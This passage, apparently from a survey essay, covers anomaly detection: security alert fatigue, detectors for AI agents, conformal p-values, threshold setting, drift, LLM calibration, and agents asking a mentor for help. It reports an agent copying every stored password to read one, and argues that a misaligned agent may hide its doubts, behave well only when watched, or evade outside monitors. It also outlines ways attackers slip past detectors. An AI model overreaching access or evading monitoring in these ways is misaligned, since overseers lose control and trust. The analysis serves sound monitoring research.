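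More recent reports also describe teams with too many alarms. Fuchs (2026), in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs*, reports that large companies get 3,000 or more alerts a day. He cites a 2025 survey in which two thirds of teams couldn't keep up, and adds that in many organizations nearly half of all alerts go uninvestigated. *SherAgent* (2026) reports that analysts need 10 to 20 minutes to investigate one high-severity alert. At 10 minutes each, 3,000 alerts would take 500 hours, the full working day of more than 60 people. Many alerts are less serious and take less time, but few companies have close to 60 analysts.

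Unfamiliarity is only a weak guide to which alerts deserve an analyst's time. In a random sample of 596 alerts, *SherAgent* found that over half had never occurred before, so an analyst who prioritized new alerts would still have most alerts to read. Rarity can help when combined with other clues. Yang and colleagues found that rare or abnormal patterns of alerts could help separate successful attacks from the rest.

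### AI agents at work

Companies have begun to use AI agents, which carry out computer tasks with little supervision and change what normal activity looks like. In *When the Whole Company Adopts AI*, Fishbein (2026) studied 16.9 million alerts for the security company Intezer. Only about 73,000, or 0.43 per cent, involved AI tools, but their number rose by 685 per cent between February and June 2026. Of these AI-related alerts, Fishbein classed 94.1 per cent as noise, 5.8 per cent as real security risks and 0.02 per cent, or about 15 alerts, as attacks. No company's own agent had caused a break-in.

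Intezer classified the alerts itself, and it sells automated alert handling, so it benefits if customers believe that alerts are multiplying and mostly worthless. The Hacker News, a trade news site, reprinted the report in September 2026 without independently checking it. The false alarm rate also can't be calculated from the figures, because Fishbein doesn't say how many harmless things the agents did without setting off an alarm. Alerts could have risen almost eightfold just because people used agents more.

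The examples are more persuasive than the totals. The genuine installer for Anthropic's Claude desktop set off a ransomware alarm because some ordinary installation steps resemble ransomware activity. One rule at one customer produced 55 per cent of all alerts with a "critical" verdict, and the case Fishbein described was a coding agent setting up its working environment. Engineers had written many of these rules before such agents existed. The rules were designed to detect known kinds of attack, not novelty, yet they failed in the way that Sommer and Paxson described. A rule that matches suspicious behavior stops working when legitimate programs start behaving the same way.

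Switching off the noisy rules would be risky. One agent copied every password stored on a Mac into a temporary file to read a single one. Fishbein identifies the main risk as people running agents with permission prompts turned off, so the agent acts without asking. Those sessions also produced the most false positives.

*ADR* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector that Uber built specifically for agents. In a test with 260 harmless tasks and 42 malicious ones, it raised no false alarms and caught 67 per cent of the attacks. Rival systems raised false alarms on up to 40 of the harmless tasks, or 15 per cent. Uber's agents run more than 10,000 sessions a day, so a rival with that rate would raise about 1,500 false alarms daily.

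But a test with 260 harmless tasks can't establish a very low false alarm rate. A detector that wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless tasks would have about a 7 per cent chance of raising no false alarms in the test, and would then raise about 100 a day at Uber. In use, Uber's system found hundreds of cases in which passwords or other credentials had accidentally left the company's network. Uber then added a layer to block such leaks, and 97.2 per cent of that layer's alarms were correct. But a leaked credential is a much narrower target than an attack, so that figure doesn't show how often the detector's other alarms are right.

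### How false alarms become misses

In 2013, attackers stole customers' card details from the American retailer Target. A new $1.6 million security system detected the malicious software and raised an alarm. A team in Bangalore passed the alarm on to staff in Minneapolis, who did not act on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest the staff may have been skeptical of the system's alarms.

*A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (Layman and Roden, 2023) reviews earlier experiments in which people learned that an alarm system was right 25, 50 or 75 per cent of the time. Participants responded to roughly the same share of its alarms.

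If staff respond only to the same share of alarms as are real, a sensitive detector can be worse than a less sensitive one. Suppose a detector catches 90 per cent of threats, but only 10 per cent of its alarms are real. If staff respond to 10 per cent of the alarms and can't tell which are real, they deal with 9 per cent of the threats. Suppose another detector catches only 50 per cent of threats, but 60 per cent of its alarms are real. Staff would then respond to 60 per cent of the alarms and deal with 30 per cent of the threats.

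Layman and Roden tested whether people judge alarms less well when more of them are false. They asked 52 volunteers, recruited mainly through a university, to play junior security analysts, and analysed the results of 51. Each alarm reported that somebody had logged in from two distant cities within a short time. The volunteers used a guide to decide whether to escalate the alarm to a senior analyst. One group saw 25 real alarms and 25 false ones, and the other saw 7 real and 43 false. The volunteers didn't know the proportions and received no feedback. The table gives the median for each group.

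| | 50% of alarms real | 14% of alarms real |
|---|---|---|
| Real alarms that volunteers escalated | 83% | 86% |
| Escalated alarms that were real | 80% | 33% |
| Correct decisions | 74% | 76% |
| Time taken | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |

Layman and Roden conclude that a high proportion of false alarms reduces analysts' precision, but most of that drop follows arithmetically from having fewer real alarms. The first group escalated about four fifths of the real alarms and one fifth of the false ones. At those rates, an analyst with 7 real alarms and 43 false ones would escalate about 6 real and 9 false, a precision of roughly 40 per cent. The second group probably judged each alarm about as well as the first, as its share of correct decisions suggests.

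The extra time is harder to dismiss, since both groups judged the same number of alarms. Volunteers may have needed longer because they saw too few real alarms to learn what one looks like. The experiment doesn't rule out an effect on misses. On average, the first group escalated 78 per cent of real alarms and the second 69 per cent, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. But each session lasted only about an hour, whereas analysts face false alarms for years. Layman and Roden also cite a study in which people missed more phishing emails when these were very rare, with an effect when 1 in 100 emails was malicious.

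Teams also deliberately risk missing threats to save time. *Alert fatigue is costing you* (Schonberg, 2026), also from Intezer, describes how they have come to accept setting low-severity alerts aside. The Hacker News' *One Missed Threat Per Week* (2026) notes that a team that never investigates those alerts never learns which threats it missed, so it can't correct the rules responsible. Other teams add exceptions to their rules to suppress false alarms, and *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) reports that these exceptions accumulate and persist. An attacker whose activity matches a forgotten exception can then go undetected. Attackers can also set off false alarms on purpose, to exhaust the staff or persuade them to turn the detector off.

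Some unnecessary alarms can be avoided without this sacrifice. *Ruling the Unruly* (2025) found that rules caused significantly more work if they didn't limit repeated alerts or didn't distinguish successful attacks from failed ones. Better-designed rules reduced the work at one security center while maintaining coverage. But rules that matched a general characteristic of malicious behavior also caused more work, and people write such rules to catch attacks that a specific rule would miss.

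### When low precision is acceptable

Axelsson assumes that every alarm needs a person's attention. If an alarm only triggers a minor automatic precaution, the detector can be useful even when most alarms are false. By the cost rule, an alarm with a precision of 0.2 per cent justifies a fully protective response if the harm is more than 500 times the cost of responding. Since 2020, the supercomputing center that Yang and colleagues studied has automatically blocked the internet address involved in some alerts, without needing an analyst to review them.

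A precaution that takes little effort once may become a burden when repeated often. Suppose every alarm on Axelsson's network made a user retype a password. With 100 false alarms a day among two dozen users, each user would retype it about four times a day, which most people would put up with. With 10,000 false alarms, each would retype it more than 400 times. Automatic responses can also interrupt important work. Target's system could have deleted the malicious software automatically, but the security staff had turned that function off. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, most security centers avoid automatic responses because they don't trust the alarms enough to risk disrupting the business.

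An alarm can also trigger a second, more careful check before it reaches a person. Uber's detector first screens every session quickly and flags anything doubtful. A slower AI system then examines the flagged sessions, and can read the source code of the tools that the agent used and look up company policy. Suppose 10 sessions in 10,000 are malicious, and the first check flags 9 of them along with 500 harmless ones. Fewer than 2 per cent of its alarms are real. If the second check clears 99 per cent of the harmless sessions it examines and keeps 8 of the malicious ones, people receive 13 alarms, 8 of them real. The second check can remove most of the first check's false alarms, but it can't recover the malicious session that the first check missed.

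Several weak alarms can also add up to a strong one. If three independent detectors each catch 70 per cent of threats with a false alarm rate of 1 in 100, all three will flag only one harmless record in a million. On Axelsson's network, a rule that required all three alarms would have a precision of about 87 per cent, though it would catch only a third of the threat records. Roelofs and colleagues (2024) did better by using a model to combine alerts at a company with more than 50,000 employees. The model identified all 592 known attacks with only two false positives. Those attacks had all left some trace in the company's alerts, so the result doesn't cover attacks that set off no alarm.

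## How can the threshold be set?

Even when a system combines alarms or adds a second check, someone still has to choose a threshold. Normal examples are plentiful, so an engineer can easily measure the false alarm rate at any threshold. But the engineer can only estimate the miss rate, because there are no examples of threats that nobody has encountered.

### Stand-ins for unknown threats

To make that estimate, engineers test the detector on a stand-in, something harmful or strange that they already have. The known attacks that Forrest and colleagues ran against sendmail were stand-ins. *Setting the threshold for high throughput detectors* (Bridges, Jamieson and Reed, 2017) describes GraphPrints, a network detector tested on traffic from a small office building. Its designers chose the strictest threshold that still caught everything they knew to be anomalous in that traffic, including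 BitTorrent file sharing and occasional scans of network addresses. A thief who moved less data than a BitTorrent user might still have stayed below that threshold.

A detector built without examples of failure has the same problem when tested. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents monitors that need no failure data and look for erratic behavior and lack of progress. Agia still had to use particular tasks to find out how many failures they catch, such as closing a box in simulation and tucking in a real chair.

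If the stand-in is easier to notice than the real threat, the engineer will underestimate the miss rate. If it is harder to notice, the engineer may set the threshold too low and get needless false alarms. Testing several very different stand-ins at least shows how much the miss rate varies. Many engineers therefore start from the false alarm rate and estimate the miss rate afterwards.

### Conformal p-values

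A *conformal p-value* lets an engineer choose a false alarm rate in advance for any novelty score. The engineer sets aside *n* normal examples that played no part in building the detector and scores each one. These are the *calibration scores*. (Despite the name, they don't produce a calibrated probability.) When a new input arrives, the detector scores it and calculates

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the new score) / (*n* + 1)

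It raises an alarm if *p* is no greater than the chosen false alarm rate. Suppose two of 199 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one. Then *p* is 3/200, or 1.5 per cent, so there is an alarm if the chosen rate is 2 per cent but not if it is 1 per cent.

The method works because a harmless new input from the same source as the calibration examples is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in the combined ranking. It has a 2 in 200 chance of taking one of the top two places, which give a *p* of 1 per cent or less. The false alarm rate is therefore 1 per cent, or lower if there are ties. The scores don't have to follow a bell curve, and the result holds however the score works. The extra 1 in the formula counts the new input itself. Without it, an input that outscored every calibration example would get a *p* of zero, which would wrongly imply that no harmless input could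 score so high.

According to *ConfHit* (2026), this guarantee requires the calibration examples and the new input to be *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. This is the case when they are all drawn at random from the same source. Calibration pictures taken by day and new pictures taken at night are not exchangeable.

The guarantee covers only harmless inputs. A detector that gave every input a random score would satisfy it, raising an alarm for 1 per cent of harmless inputs but also for only 1 per cent of threats. How many threats a detector catches depends on the score, and converting a bad score to a p-value doesn't improve it. The chance that an input with a *p* of 1 per cent is harmless depends on the base rate and on how often threats get similar scores, so it needn't be 1 per cent.

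Low false alarm rates require many examples. Since *p* can never be less than 1/(*n* + 1), 99 calibration scores can't give a *p* below 1 per cent. An engineer needs at least 99,999 scores to reach a rate of 1 in 100,000, which Axelsson thought intrusion detectors needed. Axelsson's hypothetical network would produce that many records in about two and a half hours, though one evening's records would not represent a whole week. A robot that took a minute to produce each example would need 69 days of continuous work.

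*Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) points out that the guarantee holds on average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have collected, whereas a real engineer usually has one. With 99 scores and a chosen rate of 1 per cent, the detector raises an alarm only when an input scores higher than all 99. If those 99 happen to include nothing very odd, the threshold will be too low. About one engineer in seven would end up with an actual false alarm rate above 2 per cent. With 999 scores, only about one in 200 would. The paper offers adjusted p-values that make the guarantee hold for, say, 95 per cent of engineers, although the adjustment can cause the detector to miss more anomalies.

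They also prove that conformal p-values work with a standard procedure for limiting the share of alarms that normal inputs cause. Suppose a bank checks 1,000 card payments and wants that share to be at most 10 per cent on average. The procedure finds the largest number *k* such that *k* payments have p-values of at most *k* in 10,000, and flags those payments. If 20 payments have p-values of 0.2 per cent or less, the bank can flag all 20, because 1,000 normal payments would produce only about two p-values that low. This does not control alarm precision, because the procedure only separates normal payments from unusual ones and would count a customer's payment for a wedding as a correct detection.

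### Checking a robot's next moves

Sun, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Flow-based Policy Adaptation without Policy Updates*, use conformal p-values to decide when to correct a robot. A general-purpose controller proposes a short series of movements. A separate model, trained on expert demonstrations, turns random noise into the movements an expert would make in the scene the camera shows. Running this model backwards on an expert-like proposal should give something like ordinary noise. An unusual proposal tends to give larger numbers, so the novelty score is the sum of their squares. The system corrects the robot when *p* is at most 0.5 per cent, a threshold that requires at least 199 calibration scores.

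The false alarm rate was easy to measure. The system stepped in on 0.3 per cent of unaltered proposals. Misses were harder to measure because an ordinary run doesn't show which of the controller's proposals were wrong. The team therefore trained a nearly perfect controller and altered its proposals in four ways.

| Alteration | Share of altered proposals caught |
|---|---|
| Random noise added to every movement | 100% |
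| Movements slowed by a constant factor | 93% |
| Constant error added in one dimension | 76% |
| Previous proposal repeated | 34% |

The 76 per cent average depends on which alterations the team chose and on giving each of them equal weight, because the detector caught all the random noise but missed two thirds of the repeats. Sun and colleagues add that a repeated proposal may still suit the situation, so letting it through isn't always a mistake. An owner therefore can't tell from the table how many harmful movements the system would miss in a real kitchen.

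The calibration scores also came from an expert's movements, and the controller in this test had learned to imitate an expert. If another controller did the job equally well in a different style, its movements would not be exchangeable with the expert's, and the system might interrupt it far more often than 0.5 per cent of the time.

### Many chances for a false alarm

A robot or a network monitor checks for threats again and again, so a low false alarm rate per check can still produce frequent false alarms. If the rate is 1 per cent and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 50 steps is

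1 − 0.99⁵⁰ ≈ 39 per cent

Over 300 steps, the chance is 95 per cent. Scores from neighboring steps usually rise and fall together, which tends to lower it. Over 50 steps, the chance can't exceed 50 per cent, however the steps are related.

To keep the chance of a false alarm to 1 per cent for the whole run, an engineer can divide it among the 50 steps. Each step then gets a rate of 0.02 per cent, which requires at least 4,999 calibration scores. The engineer can instead use only the highest score from each run. A new run then counts as one input, and 99 normal runs are enough for a rate of 1 per cent per run. But the threshold then depends on the highest score in each normal run, so a fault during a quiet moment has to raise the score a lot to exceed it. FIPER's thresholds set from whole runs similarly reduced false alarms but missed many more failures.

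Combining the evidence from many inputs into a single test can raise the false alarm rate above its intended level. Bates and colleagues examined a common formula for combining p-values that assumes they are independent. Conformal p-values are not quite independent, because they share the same calibration scores. When there were many calibration scores and three times as many new inputs, a combined test designed for a 5 per cent false alarm rate had a true rate of about 20 per cent. An adjustment to the formula corrects this.

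**Alarm budgets.** An engineer can also set the threshold from the number of alarms people have time to investigate. Bridges and colleagues divide that number by the number of inputs expected in the same period and use the result as the limit on *p*. Their p-values come from a fitted model of normal data instead of from calibration scores. Each p-value is the model's probability of an event at least as unlikely as the one observed.

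They tried this on simulated network traffic with about 2,500 detectors, which produced roughly 4,650 scores a minute. A budget of one alarm a minute gives a limit of 1/4,650, or about 0.02 per cent. They compared this limit with a conventional one of 0.3 per cent and with an adaptive one, recalculated every minute from the current amount of traffic.

| Limit on *p* | Alarms per minute | Attack records that raised an alarm | Alarm precision |
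|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 14 | 7.6% | 73% |
| 0.02% | 0.64 | 0.4% | 86% |
| Adaptive | 0.43 | 0.2% | 32% |

Both budgeted limits kept alarms below one a minute, but detection fell by a factor of about 20 or more. One attack leaves many records, so it can be noticed even if most of them raise no alarm. The simulated attacker began with a crude scan of the network, which set off nearly 50 alarms even under the adaptive limit. An attacker who started quietly might go unnoticed until a later, more unusual step, so a tight budget can delay detection. Precision would be far lower on a real network, because a quarter of the records in this test came from the attack recording.

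An attacker can exploit the adaptive limit by flooding the network with traffic, which pushes the limit toward zero and hides the attack. Bridges and colleagues suggest guarding against this with another detector that monitors only the amount of traffic.

**Successive anomalies.** A detector can wait for two or more unusual scores in a row. If each step has an independent 1 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of two in a row somewhere in 50 steps is about 0.5 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for at least one false alarm. The rule also delays detection, especially of less obvious threats. If a fault produces an unusual score in 70 per cent of steps, the average wait rises from 1.4 steps to 3.5, but at 10 per cent it rises from 10 steps to 110. The rule misses anything that lasts for a single step, such as a robot letting go of a vase. It reduces false alarms less when harmless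 oddities persist, such as a shadow that covers the camera for several seconds.

In 1954, the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative sum test, which adds up small deviations. Suppose that scores normally average 0 with a standard deviation of 1. At each step, the detector adds the new score to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, here 0.5. If the total falls below zero, the detector resets it to zero. Scores of 0.2, 1.4, 0.9 and 1.6 produce totals of 0, 0.9, 1.3 and 2.4. None of these scores is unusual alone, but the total keeps rising. The detector raises an alarm when the total passes a set level, here 5.

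The table compares this test with a threshold on single scores, assuming the scores are independent and follow a bell curve. Both methods give a false alarm about once in 930 steps.

| Rise in the average score | Average wait, single-score threshold | Average wait, cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52 steps | 10 steps |
| 2 | 7 steps | 4 steps |
| 4 | 1.2 steps | 2 steps |

The cumulative sum detects small, lasting changes much sooner than the other test and sudden large ones slightly later. An engineer who wants to detect both can run both tests, but this means either more false alarms or a higher threshold for each. Neither test reliably detects a rise well below the allowance, because the cumulative sum then keeps falling back to zero.

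### When normal changes

All these methods compare new inputs with a record of what used to be normal. The record goes out of date as people install new programs, cameras age and customers change their habits. Suppose harmless inputs have an average novelty score of 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the threshold is 3. About 1 harmless input in 740 then raises an alarm. If the average drifts up to 1 over the following year and nobody updates the record, about 1 in 44 does. If it reaches 2, about 1 in 6 does.

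Constant updating avoids this but lets slow threats through. A detector might compare the data leaving a computer each day with the previous day's total, and raise an alarm if it has grown by more than 20 per cent. A thief who increases the total by 10 per cent a day would never set it off, and after 30 days the computer would be sending 17 times as much as at first. The detectors in Bridges and colleagues' simulation updated themselves after every record. One kind counted how often each computer used each network port (a numbered channel for a type of traffic), so any port that an attack kept using would gradually have come to look normal.

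An engineer can keep an old baseline alongside the recent one. The thief's traffic would exceed the 20 per cent limit on the second day if compared with the total from before the theft. But an old baseline produces the false alarms that updating was meant to remove, so a person has to check from time to time whether the changes since the old one was set were legitimate, and approve a new baseline if they were. This takes work, and the person may approve a theft by mistake.

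Leaving suspicious data out of the baseline can also go wrong. GraphPrints fitted a bell curve to only the least unusual 85 per cent of its data, to stop unknown attacks from being treated as normal. Bridges and colleagues applied a limit of 1 per cent to 200 intervals of traffic, which should have produced two alarms, and got more than 60. The curve had been fitted without the most extreme values, so it unsurprisingly allowed for far fewer of them than real traffic contained.

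That comparison tests the baseline without any examples of threats. If a detector raises far more alarms than its limit predicts, its baseline is probably wrong, and Bridges and colleagues recommend a period of relearning. But an attack can also cause extra alarms, so somebody should investigate them before the detector relearns. *ConfHit* notes that statisticians have extended conformal p-values to covariate shift by giving more weight to calibration examples of the kinds that have become more common. This requires an estimate of how the inputs have changed, and it can't help with kinds of input missing from the calibration set.

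AI agents make a baseline harder to establish. *Companies struggle to know what normal looks like for AI agents* (Geller, 2026) reports that 46 per cent of security professionals in a November 2026 survey said they couldn't establish safe baselines for what agents do. *Security teams want to spot unusual AI agent behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that about two in five rated their organizations very or extremely effective at the same task. Abnormal AI, which produced the survey, sells software that detects unusual behavior, so it benefits if companies worry about this. The answers are also self-assessments. About 72 per cent of respondents said they were better prepared to detect unusual behavior from software identities than from people, yet only about half had baselines for AI agents, compared with 76 per cent for people signing in.

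In the survey, a healthcare security leader described authorized users who visit a system several times in three months and then stay away for up to a year, so even a person's normal behavior can look like a series of anomalies. An AI agent may exist for only a single job, which leaves no past behavior to compare with. Another respondent, a security chief at a software company, mentioned AI activity that lasted 30 seconds. Pogorelec suggests that a team may need to know what somebody asked the agent to do and whose permissions it used. The team could then build a baseline for each kind of task instead of each agent, though a new kind of task would still have no baseline.

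### Ranking risks and estimating them

A threshold can work on an uncalibrated score if the score ranks inputs well. Plaut gives the example of a language model that assigns a probability of 0.9 to every correct answer and 0.8 to every wrong one. The probabilities are badly calibrated, since answers given 0.8 are never right, but a threshold between 0.8 and 0.9 would catch every mistake.

Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh (2024), in *Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness*, tested whether real models behave somewhat like this. They gave 15 chat models up to 6,000 multiple-choice questions from each of five collections and recorded the probability that each model assigned to the letter it chose. The study concerns wrong answers, not attacks or unfamiliar inputs as such, but the researchers had the advantage of knowing which answers were wrong.

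Most of the models were overconfident, often assigning probabilities above 95 per cent to groups of answers of which only 60 per cent were correct. More accurate models were no better calibrated, but they were better at ranking their answers. The area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a model gives a random correct answer a higher probability than a random wrong one, rose from 0.53 for the weakest model to 0.84 for GPT-4o, the most accurate.

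Plaut and colleagues then let the models abstain. A correct answer earned one point, an abstention earned nothing, and a wrong answer lost either one point or two. With the two-point penalty, an abstention is one point worse than a correct answer and a wrong answer is three points worse, so a model should abstain if its chance of being wrong exceeds one third. A calibrated model could follow this rule by answering only when its stated probability of being correct was above 67 per cent. An overconfident model that did the same would give many answers it should withhold, including those with a stated probability of 95 per cent and a true one of 60.

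The team instead chose each model's threshold by trying different values on 20 random questions with known answers. With the two-point penalty, GPT-3.5 Turbo's score rose from 2.5 to 27.9 points per 100 questions, and the score of Llama 3.1 70B, an openly available model, rose from 42.5 to 52.0. GPT-4o, which made fewer mistakes to begin with, gained only 1.5 points. Using 10 questions worked much worse than using 20, but using half of all the questions worked only slightly better than 20.

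A few labelled examples can make up for poor calibration when the only decision is whether to answer. They are less useful when the penalty for a mistake keeps changing. If it rises from two points to ten, an engineer has to find a new threshold, whereas with a calibrated probability the engineer only has to compare it with a new number. With enough labelled answers, an engineer could also correct the probabilities, for example by replacing 95 per cent with 60 per cent. There are no labelled examples of unknown threats to do this with.

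Overconfidence seems to come from the training that turns a language model into a chat assistant. Plaut cites earlier work that found that models were well calibrated before this training, and concludes that the training distorts the information about uncertainty without erasing it. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* extends the earlier finding to open-ended questions, measuring confidence by sampling a model's answers.

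The chat models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and the team could not include OpenAI's reasoning models of the time because the company didn't give outsiders their probabilities. The 20 questions came from the same collections as the test questions, so the experiment doesn't show that a threshold would carry over to a new kind of question. It might not, because on WinoGrande, one of the five collections, the probabilities were much worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though the models were about as accurate there as on the others.

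## What should an agent do once the alarm sounds?

The chat models in the quiz experiment could only answer or abstain, but a robot or software agent usually has more options. Because an alarm doesn't identify its cause, a good response has to help against several possible causes, and the agent should be able to undo it if nothing turns out to be wrong.

### From a second look to a full stop

| Response | Cost if nothing is wrong | Speed | Reversibility |
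|---|---|---|---|
| Look again, perhaps with another sensor | Very low | Usually under a second | Complete |
| Slow down | A little lost time | Almost immediate | Complete |
| Limit what the agent can do, for example to reading files but not deleting them | Some work has to wait | Immediate if engineers have prepared the limits | Complete once somebody lifts the limits |
| Take a prepared fallback, such as pulling over | A delayed task | Seconds | High, though an opportunity may pass |
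| Ask for help | A person's time, and the wait | Seconds to hours | High if waiting is safe |
| Stop completely | The whole task, at least for now | Immediate for most software, slower for a vehicle | Depends on what the agent leaves half done |

An agent can combine these responses. A self-driving car can slow down while its cameras collect more images, and a robot that asks for help needs something safe to do while it waits for an answer.

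Suppose a hospital delivery robot detects an unfamiliar object in a corridor. Ignoring a real threat would do 1,000 units of harm. Stopping would prevent all of that harm but cause a loss of 50 units. Slowing down would prevent half of it but cause a loss of 2 units. The table shows the average loss, including the loss caused by the response.

| Chance of a threat | Carry on | Slow down | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
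| 0.2% | 2 | 3 | 50 |
| 1% | 10 | 7 | 50 |
| 5% | 50 | 27 | 50 |
| 20% | 200 | 102 | 50 |

If stopping is the only precaution, the robot should stop when the chance of a threat exceeds 5 per cent. If it can also slow down, it should slow down above 0.4 per cent and stop only above 9.6 per cent. Adding the option to slow down therefore makes the robot react to much weaker evidence but stop less often.

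A second look can reduce the average loss further. If it adds 1 to the loss and always reveals whether the threat is real, the robot needs to stop only for real threats. At a 5 per cent chance of a threat, its average loss is 1 + 0.05 × 50 = 3.5, compared with 27 for slowing down. In practice, a second look can give the wrong answer, and sometimes there is no time for one.

Mild responses also have to reduce the harm in question. Slowing down helps a robot that might hit something, but it doesn't stop an agent from leaking a password. A lower threshold causes more false alarms, so it suits responses that need nobody's attention. Requests for help should have a higher threshold because they wear people out.

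### When stopping is dangerous

*Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) recommends a default response to anything new that a system can't characterize. For a self-driving car, the default is to slow down as soon as possible to avoid hitting an unfamiliar object. The car can then work out whether the object is moving and in which direction.

On an empty road, a car has good reason to brake hard for an object it can't identify. Suppose that braking hard does 1 unit of harm and hitting a dangerous object does 10,000. The car should brake if there is more than a 0.01 per cent chance that the object is dangerous. But if a truck is following closely, and hard braking has a 2 per cent chance of causing an equally harmful collision, braking does 201 units of harm on average. The threshold rises to about 2 per cent, and the car should probably drive over something that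 looks like a plastic bag.

A fallback is safe only in particular circumstances, and an agent needs to check that they hold. A surgical robot can't simply let go of a clamped artery. A software agent that stops halfway through moving a database may leave records split between the old system and the new one.

Where no prepared response fits, the agent could try to invent one. *An Online Data-Driven Emergency-Response Method for Autonomous Agents in Unforeseen Situations* (2021) describes a separate module that monitors an agent's observations and intended actions. If the module detects an emergency, it replaces the agent's next few actions with a sequence generated on the spot. But it has to plan this sequence just when any model of the environment becomes unreliable. Wray, Jones and Laird (2025), in *Requirements for Recognition and Rapid Response to Unfamiliar Events*, add that an agent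 may lack both the time and the knowledge to assess what is happening and compare its options. This favors preparing several fallbacks in advance, with a quick test for which of them is safe at the moment.

### Why trial and error isn't enough

An agent might instead learn from experience how to respond. Most learning methods with mathematical guarantees try every kind of action and gradually favor those that work. This is sensible when a mistake does limited harm, as in choosing a restaurant, but it fails if a single mistake can ruin everything afterwards.

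Plaut and his co-authors illustrate the failure with the "Heaven or Hell" problem. An agent has to choose between two actions. One leads to a state where it earns a reward of 1 at every step forever, and the other to a state where it earns 0 forever. The agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and if it chooses wrongly, it can't use what it has learned. Over 1,000 steps, an agent that guesses earns about 500 on average, and no strategy does better.

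Whether this counts as failure depends on how theorists measure success. Some compare the agent with the best that anyone could do from the agent's current position. By that standard, an agent in Hell is doing perfectly well, because nobody could earn more there. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, use a stricter comparison. They give the agent a *mentor*, a supervisor who can show it what to do, and imagine each of them starting from the same state and acting separately for *T* steps. The agent's *regret* is

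regret = mentor's expected total reward − agent's expected total reward

If the mentor would choose Heaven and the agent chooses Hell, regret grows by 1 at nearly every step. The goal is for regret to grow more slowly than the number of steps, so that the average regret per step shrinks toward zero. For example, if regret is 1,000 after 10,000 steps and 10,000 after a million, the average falls from 0.1 to 0.01.

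### Learning from a mentor

The agent could match the mentor by asking at every step, but then it would be of little use. Plaut and colleagues therefore want the number of questions to grow more slowly than time as well. Their agent starts with no knowledge of its environment and repeats the following steps.

1. A standard learning method proposes an action for the current state.
2. The agent finds the most similar stored state in which the mentor took that same action.
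3. If there is no such state, or it is farther away than a threshold, the agent asks for help, copies the mentor's action and stores the example.
4. Otherwise it takes the proposed action. It also asks the mentor at random moments, which keeps training the learning method.

The agent checks whether the proposed action is familiar, as well as the scene. Suppose the coffee robot once asked about a vase, and the owner guided the robot's arm around it. When the vase later stands a few centimeters to the left, the robot can go around it again without asking. But if the learning method proposes pushing the vase aside, the robot asks, because it has no similar example of the owner doing that.

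This works only if what the mentor did in one state is a good guide to similar states. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*. Take the probability of avoiding disaster when the agent does what the mentor would do in the current state. Then take the probability when it copies what the mentor did in a stored state. The difference must satisfy

difference in probability ≤ *L* × distance between the two states

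where *L* is a fixed number. If *L* is 0.001 per centimeter and the vase has moved 5 centimeters, copying the old action adds at most half a percentage point to the risk.

Small risks add up, however. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), on which the later result builds, multiplies the chances of avoiding catastrophe at each step to get the chance of surviving the whole run. An agent with a 99.9 per cent chance of staying safe at each step has only a 37 per cent chance of getting through 1,000 steps. The designers therefore make the familiarity threshold stricter as runs get longer, so that the total added risk shrinks toward zero.

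The last part of the proof connects safety with reward. In a disaster, the agent can lose at most the reward from the whole run. If copying the mentor raises the risk of disaster by 1 percentage point over a run of 10,000 steps, and each step earns at most 1, the agent loses at most about 100 on average, or 1 per cent of the possible total. Plaut and colleagues conclude that both regret and the number of questions can grow more slowly than time, even when some mistakes are irreparable. They believe this may be the first such proof for an agent in an unknown environment with unlimited states and no chance to start over.

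An earlier paper, *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), came close. It describes an agent that defers to a mentor less and less often while eventually doing at least as well as the mentor, and possibly better. But according to Plaut and colleagues, its guarantee doesn't account for earlier errors, so an agent could meet it even after doing irreparable damage.

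The newer guarantee is weak in practice when the agent's situation has many independent properties, because the agent then needs vastly more examples to have one near every possible state. A grid with ten divisions per property has 10 cells for one property and 10 billion for ten. The table shows how the limit on questions scales in a run of a million steps, ignoring constant factors.

| Properties needed to describe a state | Questions, as a share of steps |
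|---|---|
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 10% |
| 10 | 53% |
| 100 | 93% |

These are upper limits, and an agent that mostly encounters similar states would ask far less often. Plaut and colleagues also expect that starting the agent with a set of examples would help greatly. They don't consider the algorithm ready for practical use, partly because it needs to measure distances between states perfectly, which amounts to having a perfect novelty detector.

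### Will the agent ask, and will anyone answer?

The theorem limits how often one agent asks for help, but a mentor may have many agents. A mentor who can answer 12 requests an hour can serve at most 12 agents if each makes one request an hour. In practice the number will be lower, because requests come in bursts. If a supplier redesigns its website overnight, all 12 agents may find it unfamiliar the next morning and ask at once, and the last will wait an hour for an answer.

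Plaut replies that supervision on request saves effort and that high-stakes agents need at least partial supervision. Both points seem right, but neither increases the number of supervisors. Sharing answers might help more, because if the 12 agents pool their examples, one answer about the new website could serve them all, though a wrong answer would also reach them all.

A misaligned agent may also keep its doubts to itself, which is why Plaut wants training to leave agents uncertain about their objective. The mentor model suggests how this could work. Its agent never observes its reward, so the mentor's actions are its only evidence of what it should do.

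But that agent asks because its programmers wrote a rule that makes it ask. A developer who trains a large neural network can reward it for asking, but can't tell from the trained network why it asks or whether it will continue. Plaut notes that nobody can observe an agent's true goal directly, and that an agent may behave well only while people are watching. His proposal describes what successful training would achieve, but gives developers no way to confirm that they have achieved it.

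Engineers can depend less on the agent's honesty by putting the detector outside the agent, as in the emergency-response module. The agent then can't suppress an alarm by claiming to be sure. It could still do harm in ways that look ordinary, which an outside detector would also miss.

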